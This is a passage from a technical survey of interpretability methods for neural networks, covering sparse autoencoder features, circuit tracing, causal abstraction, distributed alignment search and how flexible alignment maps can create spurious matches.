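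A random network still carries information about which token it is processing, so an SAE can find features for particular tokens and a language model can label them correctly. Most features in the random networks responded to one or a few tokens, even in late layers, while features in later layers of the trained networks were less tied to particular tokens. Heap and colleagues accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but they found that an average label score can't show which ones do.

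Some measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the dependence of a layer's output features on its input features was always substantially sparser in trained networks than in random ones. This is better evidence because it concerns what a layer computes as well as what its activations look like.

### What a label claims

Labels are usually claims about representation, so a checker can apply the three conditions from Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*: information, use and possible misrepresentation. Predicting when a feature will be active tests only whether it carries information, while interventions provide evidence about use. To test for misrepresentation, a checker can look at the model's mistakes. In one of Harding's examples, a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across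 the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, the relevant activations should resemble those for a verb, and changing them to match a noun should make the model classify the sentence as grammatical.

The misrepresentation condition also helps to decide whether the network or the feature's label is mistaken. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on text about other bridges and tourist sights. If the model then treats that text as though it were about the Golden Gate Bridge, the feature misrepresents the text. If the model instead uses the weak activation to continue a passage about sights in general, the label is too narrow.

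*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves this condition out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. A forum post, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, points out that when a language model seems to be wrong about the world, it may still be predicting text well, and so has made no mistake by the standard of text prediction. Harding partly avoids this problem by defining every task together with a measure of how good each output is. Someone checking an explanation has a practical reason to keep the condition, because they can use it to predict which errors the network will make and work out how to correct them.

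### Whether another SAE finds the same features

Even if a feature passes these tests, many others might have passed too. Leask and colleagues call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (its features don't break down into smaller ones). They give evidence that the features SAEs find don't meet any of these three conditions.

Dictionary size affects which features appear. In one case of feature splitting, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. In *absorption*, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs that the general one should cover. A feature for words starting with L may be inactive on "lion" if the dictionary has a separate feature for that word, just as the feature along h₁ became inactive on (1, 1). Labels based on a feature's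 strongest activations don't reveal these gaps, and a test on 50 random passages would probably miss them.

To test whether features were atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in a large SAE's dictionary. The second SAE approximated each direction as a sum of about four directions from a new dictionary of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only the descriptions of the pieces picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time. But the pieces explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions. The network also may not build its Einstein feature from these pieces, since the second SAE also optimises compactness.

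Changing only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights, also changes the features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs of 32,768 features on the same MLP in Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. They paired the features to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of features were shared. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Many of the unshared features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to word fragments.

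In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. About 8% were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens. SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of feature strengths had almost no unstable features, but their reconstructions were less accurate.

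Unstable features mattered less to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable or unstable features from the reconstruction and ran the rest of GPT-2 on the result. Removing unstable features did much less damage, even though the researchers removed four times as many of them because they were active less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns such as punctuation and word fragments.

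The unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a small artificial example with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, where eighty pointed in general directions and twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly. The plane raised the same problem as h₁ and g₁. Each SAE represented it with different directions, so a given feature there reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs.

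The evidence for this account is weaker in GPT-2. The effective dimension of the unstable features was about 60% of the whole space's, and a random subspace of that size captures about 60% of the variance of typical directions, so only agreement well above that level is informative. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that other causes may explain some of the unstable features. If their account is right, a group of features may be a better candidate for a part of the network than any single feature in the group.

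Stability is still a useful test because it revealed a failure that label scores missed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but many still had high-scoring labels. But a stable feature isn't necessarily a component. All 96 SAEs had the same objective and data, which could be why they all learned "blue square". In a smaller comparison, *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* reports that changing the training data affected the features more than changing the seed did.

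### Circuits in a replacement model

To explain a behaviour with features, a researcher also needs to know how the features affect one another. One tool for this is a *transcoder*, a sparse network that takes an MLP's input and approximates its output using only a few active features at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses *cross-layer transcoders*, in which each feature takes its input from one layer and contributes to the approximated MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these transcoders gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement model had the same top next-token prediction as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest tokens.

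To explain one output, Ameisen and colleagues make the replacement exact for a single prompt. They keep the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run, and add an error term wherever the transcoders' output differs from an MLP's. The contribution of feature s to a later feature t is then

aₛ · wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the strength of s and wₛₜ is the total weight of the direct paths from s to t. The input to t is the sum of all such contributions. An *attribution graph* shows the contributions as arrows between tokens, features, error terms and possible outputs. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes at the cost of 20% of the behaviour explained. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph has three main paths. They start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", and pass through features that promote each word's first letter.

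The corrected replacement matches the original's output by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the two work the same way. Suppose a replacement for the AND network ignores h₁ and computes h₂ − 1.5. On the input (1, 0) it gives −1.5, while the original gives −0.5, so an error term of 1 makes them agree. The graph has no arrow from h₁, but lowering h₁ to 0 changes the original's output to −1.5, while the corrected replacement's output stays at −0.5.

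A circuit found in the replacement model is therefore a hypothesis about the original network. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original model along a feature's direction and checked whether later features and the output changed as expected from the graph. The changes generally matched qualitatively, with some deviations. This is better evidence that the main arrows are real than that their sizes are exact.

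The graph leaves out some of the computation. Error terms have no incoming arrows, so the graph doesn't explain whatever they carry. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a method that uses no replacement model or patching and looks for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. For transcoder graphs, the open-source library *circuit-tracer* lets anyone set features to chosen values and see how the original model's output changes.

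### Useful features that aren't unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. This defence replaces the claim that the features are components with one that is easier to test, that they are more useful for some task than a simpler alternative.

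On some tasks, the features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns are no more useful than random directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well a single feature could identify a concept such as a text's language, topic or sentiment. At one sparsity setting, ordinary SAEs had an accuracy of 0.70, and so did SAEs with fixed random directions. With tens of thousands of random directions, some will match a common concept by chance. Learned directions were more useful for reconstruction, where an ordinary SAE explained 85% of the variance and one with random directions explained 58%. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a convenient task isn't enough to establish when it will carry over to other conditions, and that doing so requires causal assumptions.

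How much uniqueness matters depends on how the SAE is used. A researcher who uses an SAE to suggest hypotheses loses little if another SAE would have suggested different ones, because the researcher can test each hypothesis on the original network. Gerasimov and colleagues also show that pooling features from several runs and keeping those that recur most often gives a more stable dictionary with almost no loss of accuracy.

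A stable dictionary can still be incomplete. Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs of the same MLP, about 35% of the features in each were missing from all the others. Finding no deception feature in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network has none.

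## Testing a proposed algorithm with causal abstraction

Researchers who study circuits and SAE features start from parts of the network. They can also start from an algorithm that would solve the task and test whether the network carries it out. The theory of *causal abstraction* makes this question precise by treating the network as a detailed causal model and the algorithm as a simple one. The network carries out the algorithm if matching interventions on the two models have matching effects.

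### A network built to follow an algorithm

The algorithm can be the circuit in which B₁ records whether the first pair of objects matches, B₂ records whether the second pair matches, and the answer is "yes" if B₁ equals B₂. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small neural network by hand so that it follows this algorithm.

The network has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. Its first hidden layer has two units for each pair:

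u₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), u₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), u₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

If x₁ and x₂ match, u₁ and u₂ are both 0. If they differ, one unit is 1 and the other is 0. The sum u₁ + u₂ is therefore a = |x₁ − x₂|, and u₃ + u₄ is b = |x₃ − x₄|. The remaining layers compute

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)),

where 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no".

| a, b | Value before the ReLU | y | Answer |
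|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

For inputs of 0 and 1, |a − b| would be enough. The second term matters when arbitrary numbers represent the objects, because two mismatched pairs can then differ by different amounts. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, |a − b| is 0.5, and subtracting 0.99 × 1.1 brings y down to 0, the right answer.

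The hypothesis is that u₁ and u₂ together encode B₁, which is 1 when the first two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise, and that u₃ and u₄ encode B₂ in the same way for the last two. One test uses the base input (0, 0, 1, 0), where only the first pair match. On this input, a is 0, b is 1 and the output y is 0.01, which means "no". In the source input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair differ, so B₁ is 0. Copying that value into the algorithm's run on the base makes B₁ and B₂ equal, so the algorithm predicts "yes". Copying u₁ and u₂ from the source into the network's run on the base makes a and b both 1, and y becomes 0, which means "yes", as predicted.

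Copying u₁ alone would also have worked here, but it fails with the source (0, 1, 0, 0), where the mismatch shows up in u₂. Copying both units gives the predicted answer for all 256 combinations of base and source, while copying only u₁ gives it for 176, or 69%. The two units therefore encode B₁ only as a pair.

### The formal definitions

Write L for the detailed model, H for the simple one, and Run(M) for the values that all the variables of a model M take when it runs. Two functions connect the models: τ converts states of L into states of H, and ω converts interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an *exact transformation* of L if

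τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers, where Lᵢ is L after that intervention. The left side intervenes on the network, runs it and converts the result. The right side converts the intervention first, then applies it to the algorithm and runs that. Both routes must end in the same state, a condition that *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes by saying that the two operations commute. The functions needn't cover every state or intervention of L, but every one in H must correspond to something in L.

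An exact transformation can define one of the algorithm's variables by mixing quantities from all over the network. *Constructive abstraction* is stricter because it assigns each variable X in the algorithm its own set of network variables, Π_X, and a function π_X that converts their values into a value of X. The sets can't overlap, and some network variables may belong to none of them. The algorithm H is a constructive abstraction of the network L if H is an exact transformation of L under the τ and ω that these functions define. The sets and functions make up the alignment map.

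In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues prove that three operations are enough to build any such simplification. The first drops variables, such as the second hidden layer of the equality network. The second merges variables, such as u₁ and u₂. The third merges values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both count as "differ".

In this kind of abstraction each part is a group of the variables that L already has, which for a neural network usually means neurons. *Abstraction-under-translation* removes that restriction. Relative to a class 𝒞 of permitted translations, H is an abstraction-under-translation of L if

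H is a constructive abstraction of T(L) for some translation T in 𝒞.

The researcher may first redescribe the network in new variables and then group those variables. The AND network whose weights rotate its inputs by 20 degrees fails the test when its neurons are used as the variables, but passes once 𝒞, the set of allowed redescriptions, includes rotations. Geiger and colleagues propose defining a system as implementing an algorithm when it passes this test with redescription allowed.

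The choice of 𝒞 determines what can count as a part. If 𝒞 contains only the trivial translation, parts must be groups of neurons, and if it contains rotations, they can be subspaces. If it contains every translation, even the circuit with D₁ and D₂ implements the algorithm with B₁ and B₂. *Causal Abstraction* treats this freedom as an advantage, because the theory doesn't rule out any kind of part in advance. That is a fair defence, but the proposed parts then have to come from outside the theory.

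### Distributed alignment search

Nobody can try every rotation of a large layer. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns one by gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains a network. To look for B₁, a researcher would do the following:

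1. Choose a layer, and the number of dimensions k that B₁ may occupy there.
2. Draw a base and a source, and use the algorithm to work out the right answer after copying B₁ from the source into the base.
3. Rotate the layer's activations on both inputs, replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation so that the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's answer, and repeat with new pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.
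5. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on pairs that played no part in the training.

If R is the rotation and P keeps the first k coordinates while setting the rest to zero, step 3 replaces the base activations h_b with

R⁻¹(P·R·h_s + (1 − P)·R·h_b),

where h_s is the source's activations. To look for two variables at once, the researcher gives each its own block of coordinates.

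Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three ReLU layers on the equality task, using random vectors as the objects. It was perfectly accurate, even on new objects. They then tested three algorithms, each of which also solves the task. One computes both relations, as B₁ and B₂ do. Another computes only the first pair's relation as a separate step, and the last stores only the identity of the first object and leaves everything else to the final step. These are the IIAs in the first layer, where chance is about 0.50:

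| What the algorithm computes on the way | Best learned rotation | Best window of neighbouring neurons | Neurons closest to the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| The first pair's relation | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| The first object's identity | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

So the network computes the two relations, but in directions that mix neurons. This is surprising because the activations come directly from a ReLU, where individual neurons are the most plausible candidates for parts. The scores for both relations were at most 0.67 in the second layer and close to chance in the third, probably because the network had already combined the two relations.

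The figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the pairs used to train the rotation, although the team also generated 19,200 test pairs. Overfitting is unlikely to explain them, because a rotation of 16 neurons, the size of the smaller network's layers, has only 120 adjustable angles, and there were 640,000 training pairs. It is less certain that groups of neurons fail. The search tried only windows of adjacent neurons, although the order of neurons in such a layer is arbitrary. It missed at least one better group, since the neurons closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73 and the best window scored 0.60.

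### What the search assumes about the parts

DAS looks only for the variables in the algorithm it is given. It also needs to be given a location to search, and so assumes that each variable is in one place at one stage of the computation. *PLOT* (2026) points out that finding the right place can require fitting and testing a separate rotation at many sites. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to the language model BERT, they searched the activations at only one token, because a rotation covering all the tokens would have been too large.

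DAS also assumes a size for the subspace. The subspace must be large enough to hold the variable, but one that is too large can hold other things as well. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS requires a manual search over sizes. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called boundless DAS that learns the size along with the rotation.

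The BERT experiment shows that a high score on a large subspace can be misleading. The model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs from it in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. In layer 9, DAS found a 256-dimensional subspace for each variable, with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation, learned inside the subspace for word implication, located the identity of a single word there with an IIA of 0.98.

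The subspace apparently held the two words, which BERT could still compare later. Copying both words from the source has the same effect on the answer as copying the relation between them, so IIA could be perfect even if the description of the subspace was wrong. In the equality network, the same follow-up test scored at most 0.51, which is good evidence that its first layer holds the relation itself.

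Finally, a rotation can only find variables that lie in flat, perpendicular subspaces. Five features that overlap in a plane, as in the small network that Elhage and colleagues trained, can't each have their own perpendicular axis. Allowing nonlinear maps would relax this limit, but a more flexible map carries a greater risk of creating the match between the algorithm and the network. Even standard methods may exploit what *Parasite Features* (2026) calls spurious pathways.

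DAS therefore drops the assumption that neurons are the parts. It still assumes that a part is a subspace of a given size and location, corresponding to a variable the researcher already had in mind. These assumptions have been productive. For instance, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses DAS and concludes that the language model Llama handles cyclic concepts by ordinary base-10 addition.

### Reading a score below 100%

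Trained networks seldom match an algorithm exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define *approximate abstraction*. The checker chooses how to score the similarity between the network's converted state and the algorithm's state, how often to sample each intervention, and whether to summarise the scores by their average, their worst value or something else. IIA is the special case that scores each intervention 1 if the two final answers agree and 0 if they don't, then averages the scores. An IIA of 90% therefore doesn't show how far apart the answers are in the other 10% of cases, or whether those cases have anything in common.

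An average also depends on how many of the swaps should change the answer. If the base and source are always the same input, nothing changes and IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy. In the hand-built equality network, swapping u₁ alone scored 69% overall, with 88% on pairs where B₁ has the same value in the base and the source, and 50% on pairs where it differs. A swap with no effect would score 100% and 0%, or 50% overall. Reporting the two kinds of pair separately is therefore more informative.

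Li and colleagues looked for the inputs on which an explanation works. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to evaluate "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are simple conditions on the input, each true half the time. Using DAS, they found a site in layer 7 that seemed to encode the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. They then linked two inputs if swapping the site's values between them gave the predicted answer in both directions, and searched for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs were linked.

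In the group they found, "p and q" was nearly always false, and when it is false the answer is r. The site encoded r, which looks like the answer until someone swaps between an input where "p and q" is true and one where it is false. The score fits this reading, because if p, q and r are independent, a site that encodes exactly r would have an expected IIA of 81% when tested as the final answer. Li and colleagues then made "p and q" a separate variable and repeated the procedure. This recovered the whole algorithm step by step and distinguished it from "(p or r) and (q or r)", which gives the same answers by different steps.

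They obtained a similar diagnosis for Gemma 2 2B, which read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. They hypothesized that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. This held for the first three statements and the last one but failed for those in between. When they limited the hypothesis to the first three positions and the last, the IIA on new inputs was 90%.

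Another of their cases shows why the type of pair matters. They used a version of DAS to find the subspace in which Llama 3.1 8B encodes the language spoken in a city, and its IIA on new pairs was only 14%. IIA was about 98% when both cities were English-speaking, and about the same when both were Spanish-speaking. Swaps between cities that share a language shouldn't change the answer, so even a subspace with little influence on the answer would score well on these pairs. Successful swaps between cities with different languages would be real evidence that the subspace encodes language, but those swaps mostly failed.

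A researcher can always raise the score by writing the network's mistakes into the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm, without the mistakes, may explain more even though it fits less well. It may predict more in new situations, and it allows us to say that the network misrepresented an input when it went wrong. We couldn't say this if every mistake were part of the algorithm.

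The score is also an estimate from a sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) warns that researchers may watch the score during the test, or steer the test towards suspected failures, and then report a single number as though they had done neither. A checker should ask how the team chose its pairs and when it decided to stop.

### Comparing the intermediate steps

IIA compares only final answers, although an exact transformation requires every variable to match. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out axioms that cover the intermediate steps too. They divide the network into a sequence of steps, usually layers or blocks, and require the explanation to have the same number. For each step i, a function αᵢ converts the network's activations into the explanation's symbols, and γᵢ converts symbols back into activations. The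 four main axioms differ in what they compare and in how much of the network the explanation stands in for:

| | Compare the symbols after step i | Compare the network's final output |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation performs steps 1 to i | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |
| Explanation performs only step i | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |

Write N for the network, E for the explanation, and N≤ᵢ and N>ᵢ for the network's steps up to i and after i. The two prefix axioms are then

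αᵢ(N≤ᵢ(x)) = E≤ᵢ(α₀(x)) and N>ᵢ(γᵢ(E≤ᵢ(α₀(x)))) = N(x).

Each axiom must hold for at least a proportion 1 − ε of inputs x. The component axioms start step i from the network's own state, so errors from earlier steps don't count. Both kinds of axiom are necessary because small errors can build up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on half of them.

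Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a two-layer transformer that they had trained to decide whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula had ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₂", and up to five variables. According to their explanation, the first block parses the formula into a list of clauses, 34 neurons in the second block test different assignments of true and false to the variables, and the output layer checks whether any of these neurons is active. Palumbo and colleagues described the neurons in two ways. The simpler description lists the assignments that activate each neuron. The more detailed one uses a decision tree, which also accounts for assignments that make a neuron less active.

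| Description of the 34 neurons | Wrong about which neurons are active | Changes the final output |
|---|---|---|
| List of assignments | 30.9% of formulas | 0.3% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% of formulas | 1.3% |

The percentages are upper confidence limits on the error rate. The simpler description preserved the output better but was much worse at predicting what the neurons do. Someone who checked only the outputs would have preferred it, which is the best argument for testing the intermediate steps directly.

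The replacement tests also have a weakness. They produced these results only when γ set each active neuron to 2, an arbitrary high value, although α counts a neuron as active above 0.5. Without this boost, the output changed on 13.5% of formulas for the lists and 24.9% for the trees. An artificially strong signal may work where the normal one would not, which makes Craver and colleagues' matching condition relevant.

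Whether an explanation satisfies the axioms also depends on what counts as the same intermediate value. Palumbo and colleagues tested an explanation by Neel Nanda and others of a network that adds numbers modulo 113 using sines and cosines. The explanation matched perfectly when they treated two intermediate values as equal if everything downstream responded identically. Its second step failed on essentially every input when they instead rounded the values to one decimal place.

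Their definition of a valid explanation is explicitly relative to the chosen division into steps, so it can't show that the division is right. Unlike interchange interventions, its tests never change B₁ while leaving the rest of the input's effects alone, because each replacement uses the value that the explanation gives for the same input. The D circuit therefore satisfies all four axioms as an implementation of the B algorithm, with α calculating B₂ from D₁ and D₂ and γ reversing the calculation. Swapping D₁ on its own would expose the difference, because the answer stays the same where the algorithm predicts a change.

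## Checking whether the mapping, rather than the network, produces the match

Distributed alignment search adjusts a map until the network seems to follow the proposed algorithm. A high score may mean that the network does follow the algorithm, or that the map itself computes part of it. Philosophers raised a version of this worry long before anyone could train such a map.

### The rock that runs every program

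According to an early theory, a physical system carries out a computation if someone can map its physical states onto the computation's states so that they occur in the right order. Hilary Putnam, who had once held a similar view, later argued that it makes computation trivial. Suppose a rock passes through four different physical states in four seconds, and a program alternates between two states, A and B. If we label the rock's first and third states A and its second and fourth states B, then by this theory the rock has run the program. We could choose other labels to make it run any other four-step program. John Searle similarly argued that, by the same standard, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules must have the right structure.

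David Chalmers replied that such a mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. A computer running the program would also have gone from A to B if someone had put it into A at another time, and the labels give no reason to expect this of the rock. He also required the computation's states to have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system, with matching causal relations between the parts. Geiger and colleagues offer causal abstraction as a more exact version of this idea, since it compares the two systems under interventions. But Chalmers refers to suitable parts, and an alignment map can define a network's parts in many ways.

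### How a map can do the algorithm's work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the triviality problem returns if the map can be any one-to-one function. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, for all interchange interventions:

- *Countable inputs*: someone could in principle list the inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
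- *No lost information*: two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- *Reachable outputs*: in every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- *Enough room*: the network can give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, and still have a spare neuron in every layer.
- *Correct answers*: the network solves the task.

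These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random starting weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail for a language model whose last layer is too narrow for every token to be a possible top choice, but this seems rare in practice.

The AND network is enough to illustrate the proof. One algorithm for AND first checks whether the two inputs are equal, then answers "yes" if they are equal and the first input is 1. This algorithm is always correct, but the network doesn't implement it, because the network's output depends only on the sum h₁ + h₂.

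The map first assigns each hidden state a code number and puts that number in both of the state's new coordinates. The state for the inputs (0, 0) becomes (1, 1), the state for (1, 0) becomes (2, 2), the state for (0, 1) becomes (3, 3), and the state for (1, 1) becomes (4, 4). Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so the first can stand for the equality variable, which is true when the code is 1 or 4.

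Copying the first coordinate from the source (0, 0) into the base (1, 0) gives (1, 2), a combination that no input produces. The algorithm predicts "yes" because the source's inputs are equal and the base's first input is 1. The map does not yet assign a hidden state to (1, 2), so whoever builds it can pick an unused state that makes the network output "yes", such as h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 0. Doing the same for the other 11 mixed codes makes every swap match.

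The general proof repeats these two steps layer by layer. Real inputs and swaps produce only countably many states, while uncountably many activation settings lead to each output, so an unused setting is always available. The map is a valid translation because it loses no information. But whoever builds it has to work out the algorithm's answer first and then look for activations that produce it.

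### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks to act as maps, starting with the equality task that Geiger and colleagues had used. With linear maps, they got the familiar result that the two equality relations are easy to find in the first layer and hard to find in the third. With a ten-layer nonlinear map, this difference disappeared, and the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% even on networks with random weights.

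The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the task of identifying the indirect object. Their algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the second half of the sentence repeats the first name or the second. Only the two larger models learn this task in training, but with random weights, models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100%.

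A network that can't do a task can still appear to follow an algorithm for it perfectly, because IIA scores only runs that include a swap. In those runs, a reversible map can produce activations that lead to the right answer. In an ordinary run the map has no effect, because decoding undoes the encoding, so an untrained network still fails. An IIA higher than the network's ordinary accuracy is therefore a warning that the map has learned the task. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found such a gap even with linear maps.

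Sutter and colleagues also tried the maps on networks whose algorithm they had chosen. The task was to decide whether the second of three pairs matches and at least one of the other two does too. One algorithm tests the second pair together with each of the others and then combines the results. The other tests the second pair only once. They trained one network to follow each algorithm in its second layer. With linear maps, the algorithm a network had learned scored about 100% in that layer, while the rival scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With the more powerful nonlinear maps, the difference almost disappeared, so the scores no longer showed which algorithm a network had learned.

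One exception was an algorithm for the equality task that stores only the identity of the first object. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. To check whether the network had lost this information, Sutter and colleagues compared its hidden states on 1,280,000 random inputs and found no two alike. A nonlinear map trained on 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but one trained on 1,280,000 scored at most 55% on its own training data. The map was apparently too small to encode the enormous table that the proof requires.

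Maps of limited size can therefore rule out some algorithms, but the result depends on the size of the map, and there is no principled way to choose it. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. A researcher who allows any map will find whatever algorithm they look for, but allowing only linear maps means missing anything the network encodes nonlinearly. There is good evidence that some networks do encode information nonlinearly, including recurrent networks that store sequences.

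Comparing a map's scores at different stages of training can help show whether the match comes from the network or the map. The 410-million-parameter Pythia begins to learn the indirect-object task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100% both before and after this point, while a linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This suggests that the linear map was picking up something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They compare the problem to an older, unresolved debate about *probes*, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn the property by itself, so its success reveals little about the network.

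### Whether new inputs settle the question

Geiger and colleagues can accept much of this, because they hold that a network can implement an algorithm that doesn't explain it. A good explanation must also predict what happens with new inputs, so an untrained Pythia might implement the algorithm in a thin sense without being explained by it. But they recognise that a loose standard for implementation also lets in too many claims about representation, since what a part represents depends on which algorithm the system implements.

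The map for the AND network would fail on new inputs because it is only a table of cases someone has already worked out. But the maps that Sutter and colleagues trained on random Pythia models scored perfectly on sentences that were not used in the training.

But those sentences reused names from the training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model on entirely new names, they could no longer find a map that worked for the random version. For the trained version, a nonlinear map still scored 100% and a linear one did reasonably well. So prediction on new inputs distinguished the two networks only when the names were new as well.

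It is hard to know in advance which respect that is. In the equality task, the objects are random vectors, so nearly every object in the test data was new, yet untrained networks still scored over 80%. The maps can't have achieved this by memorising objects. More likely, they learned a general way to compare two objects whose details the random network had preserved. Testing on new inputs can reveal a map that has memorised its examples, but it may miss one that does part of the computation itself, because such a map may handle new inputs as well as a trained network would.

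### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

Restricting the search to linear maps isn't enough to prevent false matches. *Parasite Features*, a later paper by Sutter's team and four other researchers, shows that linear maps can create them too.

Suppose a layer's state is a pair of numbers, (g, n). The model produces a plural verb if n is positive and a singular one if n is negative, and later layers don't use g. In the test sentences, g is 1 if the subject is a woman and −1 if the subject is a man, while n is always −0.5 because every subject is singular. Someone proposes that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, and tests this with the source (1, −0.5) and the base (−1, −0.5).

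Copying g from the source gives (1, −0.5), and the verb stays singular. Copying n changes nothing. But a linear map can also rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so the tester can copy only the part of the state along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2. The source differs from the base by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to the base gives (0, 0.5). Since n is now positive, the verb becomes plural, as the false proposal predicts.

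Changing g has no effect while n stays fixed, but the diagonal swap holds n − g fixed instead, so it raises n whenever it raises g.

A rotation can raise n by at most half of the difference in g. If g were only 0.2 or −0.2, n could rise by at most 0.2, to −0.3, so no rotation would make the verb plural. A linear map that can also stretch the space has no such limit. For example, it could use g and n − 2g as its coordinates. Raising g from −0.2 to 0.2 while holding n − 2g at −0.1 then raises n to 0.3, which makes the verb plural.

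*Parasite Features* uses its title for links of this kind. A parasite feature joins a *discriminative direction*, along which the inputs fall into two groups, to a *steering direction*, along which a large enough push changes the output, when the network itself does not connect them. The map has to multiply differences along the discriminative direction by some factor k and add the result along the steering direction. This factor must meet two conditions:

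- *Swaps between groups must change the output.* If the groups lie at least 2d apart, and a push of size p is enough to change the output from any ordinary state, then 2dk must be greater than p.
- *Swaps within a group must leave it alone.* If members of a group differ by at most s, and every ordinary state is at least c away from the point where the output changes, then sk must be less than c.

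A suitable k therefore exists whenever

p / 2d < c / s,

which means that the groups are tight and far apart compared with the push that the output needs. This is the condition in the paper's main theorem. Pure rotations need a stricter version, because they can't amplify small differences.

### Two parasites in language models

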